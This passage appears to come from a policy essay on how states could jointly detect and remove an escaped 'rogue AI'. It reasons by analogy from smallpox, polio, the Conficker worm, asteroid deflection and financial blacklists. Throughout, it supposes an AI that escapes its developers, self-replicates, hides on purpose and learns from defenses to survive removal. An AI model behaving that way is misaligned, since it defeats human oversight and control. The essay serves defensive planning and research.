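Even the eradication of smallpox nearly failed. Barrett quotes a history of the campaign that calls the gap between success and failure "a narrow one". The preface to that history suggests that eradication may have depended on a pause in Sudan's civil war, which WHO had no power to arrange.

The poor countries where smallpox was still common paid about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. The rest of the world contributed about $98 million over ten years. Rich countries had long been free of the disease, but they had to keep vaccinating their own people as long as it existed anywhere. Eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, so the country recovered the equivalent of the whole international contribution roughly every eight months. At Barrett's 3 percent discount rate, the American savings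 alone are worth $5 billion, or about 50 times that contribution. For the world as a whole, the ratio is 459 to 1.

WHO's members had voted to make about a third of the assistance compulsory, but rich countries were still slow to make voluntary contributions, even when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett attributes this partly to free riding but more to governments not understanding how much they would save. The campaign also relied on assistance alone, with none of the penalties that financial blacklists impose on lax countries.

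Countries would miss out on much of this saving with a rogue AI. They could stop vaccinating once smallpox was gone, but they could not drop their defenses after removing one rogue AI, because somebody might build or release another. They would still avoid the damage that AI would have done, which might be reason enough to help the weakest states. Smallpox poses a mild version of the same problem, because laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus, and several governments stockpile vaccine in case of a deliberate release. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England.

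### Polio

Polio is harder to find. Only about one in 200 infections causes paralysis, so the virus can spread far before anyone notices. When the global eradication campaign began in 1988, polio was paralyzing an estimated 350,000 people a year. By 2003 the virus was endemic in only a few countries.

That year, several states in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating after religious and political leaders claimed that the vaccine caused infertility or carried HIV. Pfizer's disputed 1996 drug trial in the city of Kano added to the distrust. Kano State held out until mid-2004, when it accepted vaccine made in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. By 2006, virus from northern Nigeria had reached about 20 previously polio-free countries. Yemen and Indonesia each had hundreds of cases in 2005.

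Nigeria's national government supported vaccination throughout, so modeling Nigeria as a single actor would have hidden the weak link inside it. More money would not have solved the problem, because the objection was to the people offering the help. Provinces, cities and large companies can also be lax jurisdictions for a rogue AI if they control what happens locally.

Wild polio has since come close to extinction several times. The figures through 2025 come from *Polio Global update* (2026).

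| Year | Wild polio cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 |
| 2019 | 176 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | 52 |
| 2026, to early December | at least 54 |

The 2026 figure combines cases from Afghanistan and Pakistan, the only two countries where wild polio is still endemic. Afghanistan had 42 cases by October 23, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan had 12 by December 4, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026). Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, so the campaign has prevented nearly all the harm without eradicating the disease. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2026 as the target for ending endemic transmission, which the two countries have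 almost certainly missed.

The remaining gaps are small and local. Four of Pakistan's 12 cases were in the district of Bannu, where poor security has kept vaccinators from reaching some children. Afghan officials blame their country's increase on refugees returning from Pakistan. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026) reports that the two countries therefore planned to vaccinate at the same time in December. Distant countries are also exposed. *Polio Global update* (2025) records one wild case in Malawi in 2021 and eight in Mozambique in 2022, from a strain that scientists traced to Pakistan.

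Malawi and Mozambique had time to vaccinate and stopped their polio outbreaks. A rogue AI could return to a country within minutes of its removal. The poliovirus benefited from the rumor that halted vaccination in Kano, but a rogue AI could spread such a rumor itself.

### The Conficker worm

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Conficker, a worm that exploited the flaw, appeared four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the number of computers trying to break in at one monitoring site rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 an hour, which means it doubled about every three hours. In January 2009, roughly 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

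To receive orders, every infected machine generated the same list of 250 website names each day and tried to contact them all. The worm's author had a best-shot task, since registering just one of those names was enough to send new instructions. Defenders therefore had to block all 250, which made their task a weakest-link one.

The defenders could work out each day's list in advance. In early 2009 Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run domains such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, waived its fees. The lists also included names under China's .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block them sooner than the group had expected. When the group announced itself on February 12, it had already registered every name for the next ten days.

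The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version. From April 1, it generated 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains (the last part of an address, such as .org or .fr), as Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes. Earlier versions had used no more than eight top-level domains, so the change made the defense depend on more countries. If each registry independently had a 0.99 chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them did would fall from 0.92 with eight to 0.33 with 110.

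Most of the added domains belonged to countries. SecurityWeek reports that their registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and that local laws sometimes hindered blocking. Ritchie (2009), who worked for Canada's registry, told an ICANN meeting that the registries had been unprepared, with no established channel for outreach, no blocking mechanism, no policies and no spare staff. ICANN and the working group had less than a month to contact them all. A few said that their national rules forbade what the group wanted, but the vast majority helped, and the worm received no new orders on April 1.

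Perfect blocking mattered less with the new version. Each machine running it tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one missed name would let the author reach about 1 percent of those machines that day. With the old version, one missed name could let the author reach nearly all the machines. The group had made two such mistakes in March, which helped the author move almost a million machines to the new version.

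The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. On April 7, the author used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. This bypassed the registries, which had done almost everything the group asked. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the software, at $50 to $100 each.

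Even so, nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the defenders had achieved their main aim of keeping the malware's author from controlling most of the infected machines. The author appears to have stopped trying after April 2009. The Rendon Group concedes that the author may never have tried very hard, so the episode is weak evidence about how the defense would have fared against a determined opponent.

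Removing the worm went much worse.

| Date | Machines still infected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million | The Rendon Group |
| Early 2011 | About 2 million | SecurityWeek |
| About 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Asghari and colleagues |

In the typical country that Asghari and colleagues studied, the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to dwindle to one. National centers that six countries had set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, software piracy and digital development explained 78 percent of the differences in countries' peak infection levels. Users of pirated software often turn off automatic updates. Finland, which had been notifying owners of infected machines since 2005, had consistently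 low infection rates.

*We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes industrial sites that still have 10 to 70 different worms on their networks, some more than a decade old. The infected machines are too old to run modern security software and too important to switch off. Even a government willing to remove a rogue AI could run into owners with machines like these.

Conficker shows that states can live with a threat for many years without eradicating it, if the threat depends on something that defenders control. An infected computer that was cut off from the worm's author did little harm beyond trying to infect others. A copy of a rogue AI could make its own plans, so it could keep acting even if defenders blocked its communications. Blocking might still keep copies from coordinating, and it could be more effective against an AI whose weaker copies depend on stronger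 machines elsewhere.

Mozi, a newer botnet, shows how hard removal is when there is no central point to block. It infected routers and other household devices, which shared instructions directly with one another. In late 2023 an unknown party sent them a program designed to replace the infection and shut it down. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day (*MoZombie*), close to what earlier researchers had counted before the shutdown. Nobody seemed to be maintaining Mozi any more, but it survived through old flaws that device owners had never fixed.

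### Moving an asteroid

Asteroid deflection is the clearest best-shot case, because one spacecraft can protect the whole planet. On September 26, 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft, which weighed just under 600 kilograms, hit Dimorphos at roughly 6 kilometers per second. Dimorphos is an asteroid about 150 meters wide that posed no danger to Earth. It circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect of the impact by timing its orbit. The impact shortened the orbit by 32 minutes, give or take two, from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success.

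The impact changed the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimeters per second, so a real deflection would need an early start. A push along an asteroid's path around the Sun also changes how long each orbit takes, and the shift in its position grows to roughly

shift ≈ 3 × change in speed × time

The change in speed that DART produced would shift an asteroid's position by about 6,400 kilometers, the radius of the Earth, over 25 years. Deflecting a larger asteroid, or one discovered later, would take a heavier spacecraft, several spacecraft, or a nuclear explosive.

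The United States tested this without asking anyone's permission, and the mission cost only about $325 million. Nobody has the authority to decide for the whole world on a real deflection. In 2013 the United Nations endorsed two international groups, one to share warnings and one to plan missions, but they can only advise. In practice, the choice would fall to whichever country had a suitable spacecraft ready.

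Other countries would have a strong interest in that choice. In early 2025, astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 3 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further observations ruled out an impact. The possible impact points lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. If the threat had remained, a push that was too weak could have moved the impact from one country to another. A country near the original impact point might want to take that chance, while one farther along the line might not.

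An asteroid has one position, which astronomers can often predict decades ahead, and it does nothing to avoid a spacecraft. NASA could therefore rehearse on a harmless asteroid and expect the physics to be the same in an emergency. A strike on a rogue AI has many possible targets, and a successful rehearsal against one AI would be much weaker evidence that a strike on the next would work. The asteroid comparison is more useful for the question of who decides, because either kind of strike could shift the harm to countries that had no say.

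### Inventing a vaccine and delivering it

Vaccines combine the two structures. One discovery is enough for everybody, but it protects only the people who receive it.

According to Barrett, the country that gains most from a discovery has reason to fund it alone when its own benefit, B₁, exceeds the cost, C. If C is greater than B₁ but less than the benefits to all countries combined, the discovery is worth making but needs joint funding. The United States met the condition for acting alone on polio. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded research on both Jonas Salk's injected vaccine and Albert Sabin's oral one, and the whole world came to use them.

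The condition often fails for diseases that affect only poor countries. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000, a tenth of research money went to diseases that caused nine-tenths of the world's disease burden. By the same reasoning, a capable state would have a strong incentive to find a countermeasure to an AI that threatened its own power grid, but a weaker incentive if the AI did most of its damage elsewhere.

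Delivering vaccines worldwide took far longer than discovering them. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, 181 years before the last natural case. The vaccine spoiled quickly in hot climates until a reliable freeze-dried version became available in the 1950s. Americans began to receive Salk's polio vaccine in 1955, and the United States had eliminated the disease by 1979, but the worldwide campaign against it did not begin until 1988.

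The oral polio vaccine also shows how poor delivery can turn a countermeasure into a new threat. It is cheap, and volunteers with little training can give it as drops, so it suits the poorest countries. But it contains a weakened live virus that, where few people are immune, can pass from person to person and slowly regain its ability to paralyze. The late-July issue of *Polio Global update* (2026) gives 227 cases of type 2 vaccine-derived polio in 2025, down from 448 the year before but still more than four times the number of wild cases in 2025. One November 2026 update of GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) listed new detections of this type in Kenya, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda.

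The oral vaccine was still worth using, since it has prevented far more paralysis than it has caused. But these outbreaks illustrate a risk of countermeasures that spread by themselves, such as the hunter/killer AI that Vermeer considered. A self-copying tool might work as intended on well-maintained networks but malfunction on neglected ones, where nobody would be watching it.

A software countermeasure is easier to distribute than a vaccine, but it may not last as long. The vaccines of the 1950s and 1960s still protect people against wild polio, whereas a method for detecting a rogue AI might stop working as soon as the AI discovered it.

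### What changes when the threat learns

| Threat | Does it adapt to the defense? | How fast does it spread? | Can defenders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Very little | About two weeks from one patient to the next | Yes, from the rash |
| Polio | Wild virus very little, though vaccine virus can regain strength | Weeks to months between regions | Mostly not, except through sewage tests and cases of paralysis |
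| Conficker | Yes, through its author, within days or weeks | Doubled about every three hours at first | Yes, from its network traffic, though owners often did not notice |
| Asteroid | No | Does not spread | Usually, if telescopes find it early |
| Rogue AI | Probably, without human help | Perhaps doubling in days | Perhaps not, if it hides on purpose |

A rogue AI might spread more slowly than Conficker did at first, but it could hide on purpose and adapt without human help. Its ability to adapt is the largest difference from smallpox and polio, which changed so little that health workers had years to improve their methods. If a smallpox campaign failed in a district, workers could find out why and return with a better plan.

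Suppose a worldwide search removes 90 percent of an AI's million copies. Six searches that each removed 90 percent of the remaining copies would leave about one. But if the surviving copies learn from each search, so that the next one removes half as large a share, six searches would leave about 35,000, and further searches would hardly reduce that number.

Drug resistance is the closest biological parallel. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable germs and leave the hardiest to multiply. Barrett classes the prevention of resistance as a weakest-link good, because careless prescribing in one country can breed germs that no longer respond to treatment anywhere. By analogy, a lax state would shelter a rogue AI, and its weak attempts at removal could also teach the AI how to survive stronger attempts elsewhere.

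Using several methods at the same time would help. If three methods each remove 90 percent of copies, and each misses different ones, together they leave 1,000 of the million. If the methods are used one after another against an AI that learns, as in the earlier example, they leave about 43,000. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for much the same reason. This is a reason for states to prepare quietly and act together rather than make a series of separate national attempts.

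Publicity can also help an attacker. Four days after the Conficker Working Group announced itself, a version of the worm appeared that could receive updates without contacting any of the blocked names. An earlier version had used an encryption method that researchers had published barely two months before. The worm's author was evidently reading what the security community wrote, and a rogue AI could read much more of it. But the group could not have recruited over a hundred registries in complete secrecy, and trying to contact them exposed the lack of contacts and procedures. States can set up contacts and procedures before an emergency without revealing how they would find the AI.

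Helping the weakest members is still worthwhile against an adversary that learns, and it becomes more urgent if poor defenses give that adversary practice. But it is harder to be as patient as the disease campaigns. Polio workers can return to Bannu next year with the same vaccine and expect it to work, while a state that plans to search its data centers again next year may need a different method.

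## Which policies strengthen weak members, and which secure a countermeasure?

Weak members need technical aid, a clear standard and a reason to meet it. A countermeasure needs shared funding, several teams using different methods, and an advance agreement to share their findings. The main American plans of late 2026 concentrate on keeping dangerous systems from escaping their developers. They do little to help states that cannot search their own data centers or to pressure states that refuse to.

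### Paying for someone else's defenses

Aid can help a lax jurisdiction that is unable to remove a rogue AI, but an unwilling one needs a reward or a penalty.

In the earlier model, effort x succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−x) and each unit of effort costs 1. Here a rich state values success at 20 and a poor one values it at 2. Under a weakest-link structure, the poor state stops at an effort that gives a 0.50 chance of success, and the rich state has no reason to go beyond that level. If the rich state can also pay for policing in the poor one, each further unit of protection costs it 2, with 1 spent at home and 1 abroad. The rich state then adds protection until 20 × exp(−x) = 2, which gives a 0.90 chance of success.

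| Arrangement | Chance of success | Rich state's net benefit | Poor state's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid or penalty | 0.50 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| Rich state pays for all policing in the poor state | 0.90 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| Poor state keeps up its old effort and the rich state pays for the rest | 0.90 | 14.1 | 1.1 |
| Penalty that makes the poor state reach the same level alone | 0.90 | 15.7 | −0.5 |
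| Penalty of 1 on a poor state that cannot do more | 0.50 | 9.3 | −0.7 |

Aid is worthwhile for the rich state even if the poor state stops paying for anything itself, which it has reason to do if someone else will cover the gap. The rich state can limit this by making aid conditional on the poor state's own effort. A penalty of about 0.81 or more would secure the same protection at lower cost to the rich state, but it would leave the poor state worse off than having no arrangement. If the poor state cannot comply, the penalty hurts it without protecting anyone.

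Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, examine whether such donors should give money or aid in kind. Sometimes the choice makes no difference, because a government that receives free inspectors can cut its own inspection budget and spend the savings elsewhere. In the example it matters a great deal, because the poor state already polices as much as it wants to. It would spend an unconditional grant on something else, and the chance of success would stay at 0.50.

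Money is the better gift when the recipient is willing but short of funds and can do the work more cheaply than the donor. If a local inspector costs $20,000 a year and a foreign one $100,000, a grant pays for five times as many local inspectors as foreign ones. A donor could also pay for results, for example by giving a fixed sum for each data center that passes an outside audit.

National cleanup centers had no visible effect on the Conficker worm, while software piracy and digital development explained most of the differences between countries. Giving weak members licensed software that updates itself, and replacing machines too old to update, might therefore achieve more than setting up another response center.

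The choice of recipient also matters. Suppose 20 states have enough computers to host the AI. Eighteen of them are lax with probability 0.005 each and the other two with probability 0.2 each, so the chance that the AI finds no haven is 0.58. Halving the risk in the two worst states raises that chance to 0.74, while halving the risk in the other eighteen raises it only to 0.61. A donor that prefers competent, friendly partners will therefore tend to spend its money where it does less good.

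### The example of financial blacklists

Governments already have a system for pressing lax states to meet a common standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Criminals can move money through the least guarded country, much as a rogue AI could move to the most lax one.

The FATF publishes 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers. Experts from other countries visit each jurisdiction and grade both its laws and how well they work. A country with serious gaps agrees to an action plan with deadlines and goes on a public "gray list" until a visiting team confirms the reforms. The most dangerous cases go on a "black list", and the FATF calls on other countries to take measures against them, such as restricting business with their banks.

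The FATF cannot fine anyone, so its lists work largely through banks and investors, who question customers in a listed country more closely or stop dealing with them. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listing led countries to adopt laws against terrorist financing sooner, especially where they depended on international finance. Pakistan was on the gray list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 action items. In February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. But Pakistan had also been on the list from 2012 to 2015, and its first round of reforms did not keep it off.

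In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that gray-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Some of the harm falls on people with no connection to money laundering, for example when banks make it harder for migrants to send money home. In October 2024, the FATF announced that it would concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and would normally give the least developed countries more time.

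The lists have changed laws more clearly than they have reduced crime. By the FATF's own count in 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but many still enforced them poorly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielsen and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up anonymous companies. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification. Firms in reputed tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, so a reputation for laxness can be a bad guide to where the weak links are.

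A similar list for AI would need a standard for searching data centers, and none exists yet. Judging by the Vienna experiment, a clear standard would itself make cooperation easier. Graders would need to test results as well as laws. With a government's consent, they could plant a harmless program in the country's data centers and measure how long the authorities took to find it.

Members would also need something to withhold from a listed state. Advanced chips and foreign cloud services are plausible choices, because losing them would make the state a worse host for a rogue AI. Security updates would be a bad choice, because withholding them would leave more machines for the AI to capture. Lost investment could also weaken the state's defenses if it left a poor government unable to pay its inspectors.

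Market access also gives no leverage over a state that has little of it. The FATF has called for measures against North Korea since 2011, but North Korea has not complied. A government sheltering an AI for its own purposes might accept isolation too, and other states would then have to limit what that country's computers could do abroad.

### Reducing the number of possible hosts

Chip and cloud controls reduce n, the number of states that could host a dangerous system, rather than how lax each state is. They may also deprive some states of the computers they would use to search for a countermeasure, but this loss can be small.

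Suppose 40 states have large clusters and each has a 0.02 chance of being lax enough to become a haven. Five of them have serious research programs, each with a 0.30 chance of finding a countermeasure, and the other 35 have a 0.01 chance each. If the defense needs both a countermeasure and no haven, it succeeds with probability 0.39. Keeping large clusters out of 20 of the 35 weaker states lowers the chance of a countermeasure only from 0.88 to 0.86. It raises the chance of no haven from 0.45 to 0.67, so the chance of success rises to 0.57.

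The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the work that proposed deterrence by sabotage. Its nonproliferation part has three elements:

- "Compute security" means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. States would monitor shipments, keep inventories, report suspicious orders to allies and check that owners really retire obsolete chips. New firmware could let a chip report its location.
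- "Information security" means protecting the weights of the most advanced models, including from a developer's own staff.
- "AI security" means technical safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed these measures mainly to keep terrorists from getting weapons. A chip inventory would also help against a rogue AI, because governments would know which sites to search first. But it would not reveal a rogue AI running on a chip that never left its lawful owner's building, because it records only where each chip is and who owns it. Cloud companies could also check who rents their processors, which would hinder a copy of the AI that rents them itself but not one that has broken into a customer's account.

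Host-limiting controls also do little against small models like the one behind the Toronto worm, because export rules cannot recall published weights or processors already in use. The controls make most sense for an AI that needs a large cluster, and they will cover fewer dangerous systems if small models keep improving.

The American chip controls also hurt relations with China, whose cooperation the United States would probably need in an emergency. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of the proposal they made in September 2026. In late November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the two countries' improved relations. The controls may still be worthwhile despite their effect on the search for partners.

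### Funding the search

A countermeasure may be worth more to the world than it costs, but cost more than it is worth to any one state. Suppose a program costs 12 and is worth 10, 6 and 4 to three states. None would pay for it alone. They could share the cost in proportion to their benefits, paying 6, 3.6 and 2.4, under a rule that nobody pays unless the pledges reach 12. Each state's pledge is then essential, so none gains by withdrawing. But a state that thinks the others would make up the difference has a reason to withhold its pledge.

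Once the money is available, the fund must decide how many teams to support. The earlier comparison of one large program with five small ones left out the numbers in between and the effect of a larger budget. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that each method has a 0.3 chance of being a dead end and that each team has fixed costs equal to a tenth of the original budget.

| Teams | Original budget, different methods | Triple budget, different methods | Triple budget, all using one method |
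|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

With the original budget, two teams are best, and five do worse than one because half the money goes on fixed costs. With triple the budget, five or six teams are best. Pooling money therefore makes it easier to fund different methods without spreading the money too thinly, because a large fund can pay for several complete programs. But the gain comes entirely from the teams using different methods. If they all pursue the same idea, the chance of success cannot rise above 0.70, even with triple the budget and more teams.

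The fixed costs could be very high. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, expect countermeasures against dangerous AI to involve advanced AI, so the work may need help from the leading companies. It may also need data that only governments hold, such as classified intelligence or records from official networks. They compare this work to research on vaccines for dangerous pathogens, which scientists do in expensive high-security laboratories. Few sites could meet such conditions, and each additional site would increase the risk that something dangerous might escape.

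A fund could copy the approach of Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, which backed two vaccines for each of three technologies. The program could survive the failure of a whole technology, and one company's failure did not rule out the technology it was using. For a rogue AI, one pair of teams might look for signs of it in network traffic, another might work on cutting off its computing power, and a third might build tools to remove it. The fund would also have to check that the six teams did not all rely on the same commercial model for their research.

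Teams must also decide how much to share. Sharing failures saves time, but sharing early guesses can lead everyone to the same mistake. A sensible compromise would be to work separately at first and compare results on a fixed date. Against an AI whose copies double every four days, that date would have to come soon, so most of this work should be done before an emergency.

### Agreeing to share before there is anything to share

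A state that finds a countermeasure may prefer to keep it secret. An agreement to share is easier to reach before anyone knows which state will find one, since each state might be the one that needs help.

Influenza provides a precedent. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with WHO, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples under it, and manufacturers that use the system promise in advance to provide vaccines or other help in a pandemic.

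The same exchange could work for AI. A weak state with the rogue AI running in its data centers has something the laboratories need, such as recordings of the AI's network traffic or a captured copy. Promising the state early access to any countermeasure would give it a reason to report the AI, which it might otherwise conceal to avoid embarrassment.

Agreements made during an emergency have a worse record. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022, partly because rich countries had already bought much of the supply. Software does not run short in this way, but people skilled enough to install it would be scarce, and the secrecy that protects it from the AI would be hard to maintain. An agreement should therefore settle who receives a countermeasure first and who helps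 the others use it.

### Whom to call before acting abroad

States also need rules for actions that cross borders. In the earlier example, requiring a second state's agreement prevented most mistaken strikes and blocked few needed ones, but governments would have to set up the procedure beforehand.

The rules could vary with the action. A state could disconnect its own data centers or publish a repair without asking anyone. Before entering computers abroad, it could call the host government and give it a fixed time to act. Only a physical attack or the release of a self-copying tool would require another capable state's consent. At the assumed rate of copying, the number of copies would grow by about 19 percent during a 24-hour wait, which is a modest increase to accept in order to avoid attacking the wrong target. The wait would be too long if the AI were about to do something irreversible,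 so the agreement would need an exception, which states could use as an excuse to act without waiting.

The United States and China have begun to build part of this. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed at a September 2026 summit to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

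According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements as of November 17 did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Participants in RAND's exercises had wanted such a back channel before any crisis, but the channel alone would not have told them whether to believe the other side.

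### What the current plans cover

The plans that have made the most progress aim to prevent release. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that developers of the most advanced models should have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of these. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

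The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, Mascellino reports. The accord includes a remark that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Even perfect compliance by the signatories would leave every other developer uncovered. Suppose each of the six signatories has a 0.99 chance of avoiding an escape, and each of ten other developers has a 0.95 chance. The chance that none of the sixteen lets an AI escape is 0.56. Cutting each signatory's risk from 0.01 to 0.001 raises that chance only to 0.60.

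Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should go further and legislate. He proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on the speed at which AI improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

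A wait would give evaluators time to find a dangerous model before it helped to build a stronger one. It could also shorten the lead that defenders may need over open-weight models. That lead is only about four to seven months, so repeated waits of two or three months could use up much of it if competitors abroad kept their pace. This is probably one reason Amodei's earlier plan, from the fall, combined a slower pace at home with talks with China and continued export controls.

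The legislation's prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Parekh notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI.

The RAND study of loss-of-control emergencies is more useful for dealing with an AI that has already escaped. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. They want developers to rehearse their emergency procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also want governments to track computing resources, consider making incident reports compulsory, and protect employees who report dangers. These measures would help a capable, willing government a great deal.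 The main recommendations do not include money for governments that lack the staff to carry them out, or pressure on governments that ignore them.

| Plan | Tasks it mainly addresses | What it leaves uncovered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Preventing release | Other developers, and any AI that has already escaped | Signed but voluntary |
| Amodei | Preventing release | Developers beyond the reach of American law, and removal after an escape | Outline for a law, partly in force at Anthropic |
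| Hendrycks and colleagues | Denying computers, protecting weights | Small or open-weight models, and hijacked machines | Proposal from 2025 |
| Somani and colleagues | Detecting and containing an escaped AI | Aid for weak states and pressure on unwilling ones | Recommendations from 2025 |
| Zelikow and colleagues | Assessing threats, creating countermeasures | Removal in states that stay outside | Proposal from 2024 |
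| US–China channel | Warning and consultation | All other states, and what to do after an alert | Agreed in September, with key details not public |

None of the plans would pay for a search of neglected computers in a poor country. Giving this low priority may be reasonable while nobody has seen a rogue AI survive in the wild, since the search would be needed only if one escaped. But aid, inspections and trained staff take years to build up, so a state that starts after an escape will be too late to benefit from them.

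### A small coalition or nearly everyone?

Zelikow and colleagues favor starting with a core of allies, a "coalition of the ready, willing, and able". This coalition would study both hostile uses of AI and the loss of control of a misaligned system, and would develop countermeasures with private companies. Wider circles would bring in producers and suppliers, then the rest of the world. By the time they wrote in 2024, Britain and the United States had agreed to test models together, and ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. The American initiatives of fall 2026 took a different approach, with an accord among companies and a channel to China.

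A small coalition has advantages for discovery. Perhaps only one or two states could build a countermeasure that needs the most advanced AI, so a hundred more members would add few ideas. A few governments that deal with each other regularly can build trust, as the fixed pairs of Texas students did. They can also keep secrets from an AI that reads whatever it can reach. But the capable states and the friendly ones are not the same group. A coalition of democracies would leave out China, which is the most plausible second source of a countermeasure and hosts a great many machines.

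Deploying a countermeasure requires far more partners. In the earlier model of a rogue AI that chooses its targets at random, the number of copies shrinks once about 65 percent of machines are immune. If a coalition's members hold 60 percent of the world's machines and protect 95 percent of them, only 57 percent of all machines are immune, and the AI keeps growing. If they hold 75 percent and protect the same share, 71 percent are immune, and the AI declines. A coalition of large states could pass the 65 percent threshold without most of the world's governments, but removing the last copies would still require nearly all governments.

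Near-universal membership also gives a say to the countries that a strike could harm and brings in reports from places the capable states cannot easily observe. But many governments must then agree on the text. If each has a veto, the least interested state sets the standard, which recreates the weakest-link problem the agreement was meant to solve. The FATF partly avoids this by having about forty members write the rules while regional bodies commit some 200 jurisdictions to them.

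Membership could therefore differ by task. A small group could fund the search and guard its secrets, a larger one could control chips and grade data centers, and everyone could receive the countermeasure, including states that had contributed nothing. Withholding it from outsiders would punish free riding but leave the AI with computers it could still run on. Companies could deliver much of the countermeasure through ordinary software updates, without a treaty. The choice of supplier might still matter. The Nigerian state of Kano rejected one polio vaccine and accepted another made in Indonesia. Similarly, a government that suspects an American repair of being a spying tool might install the same repair from a supplier it trusts.
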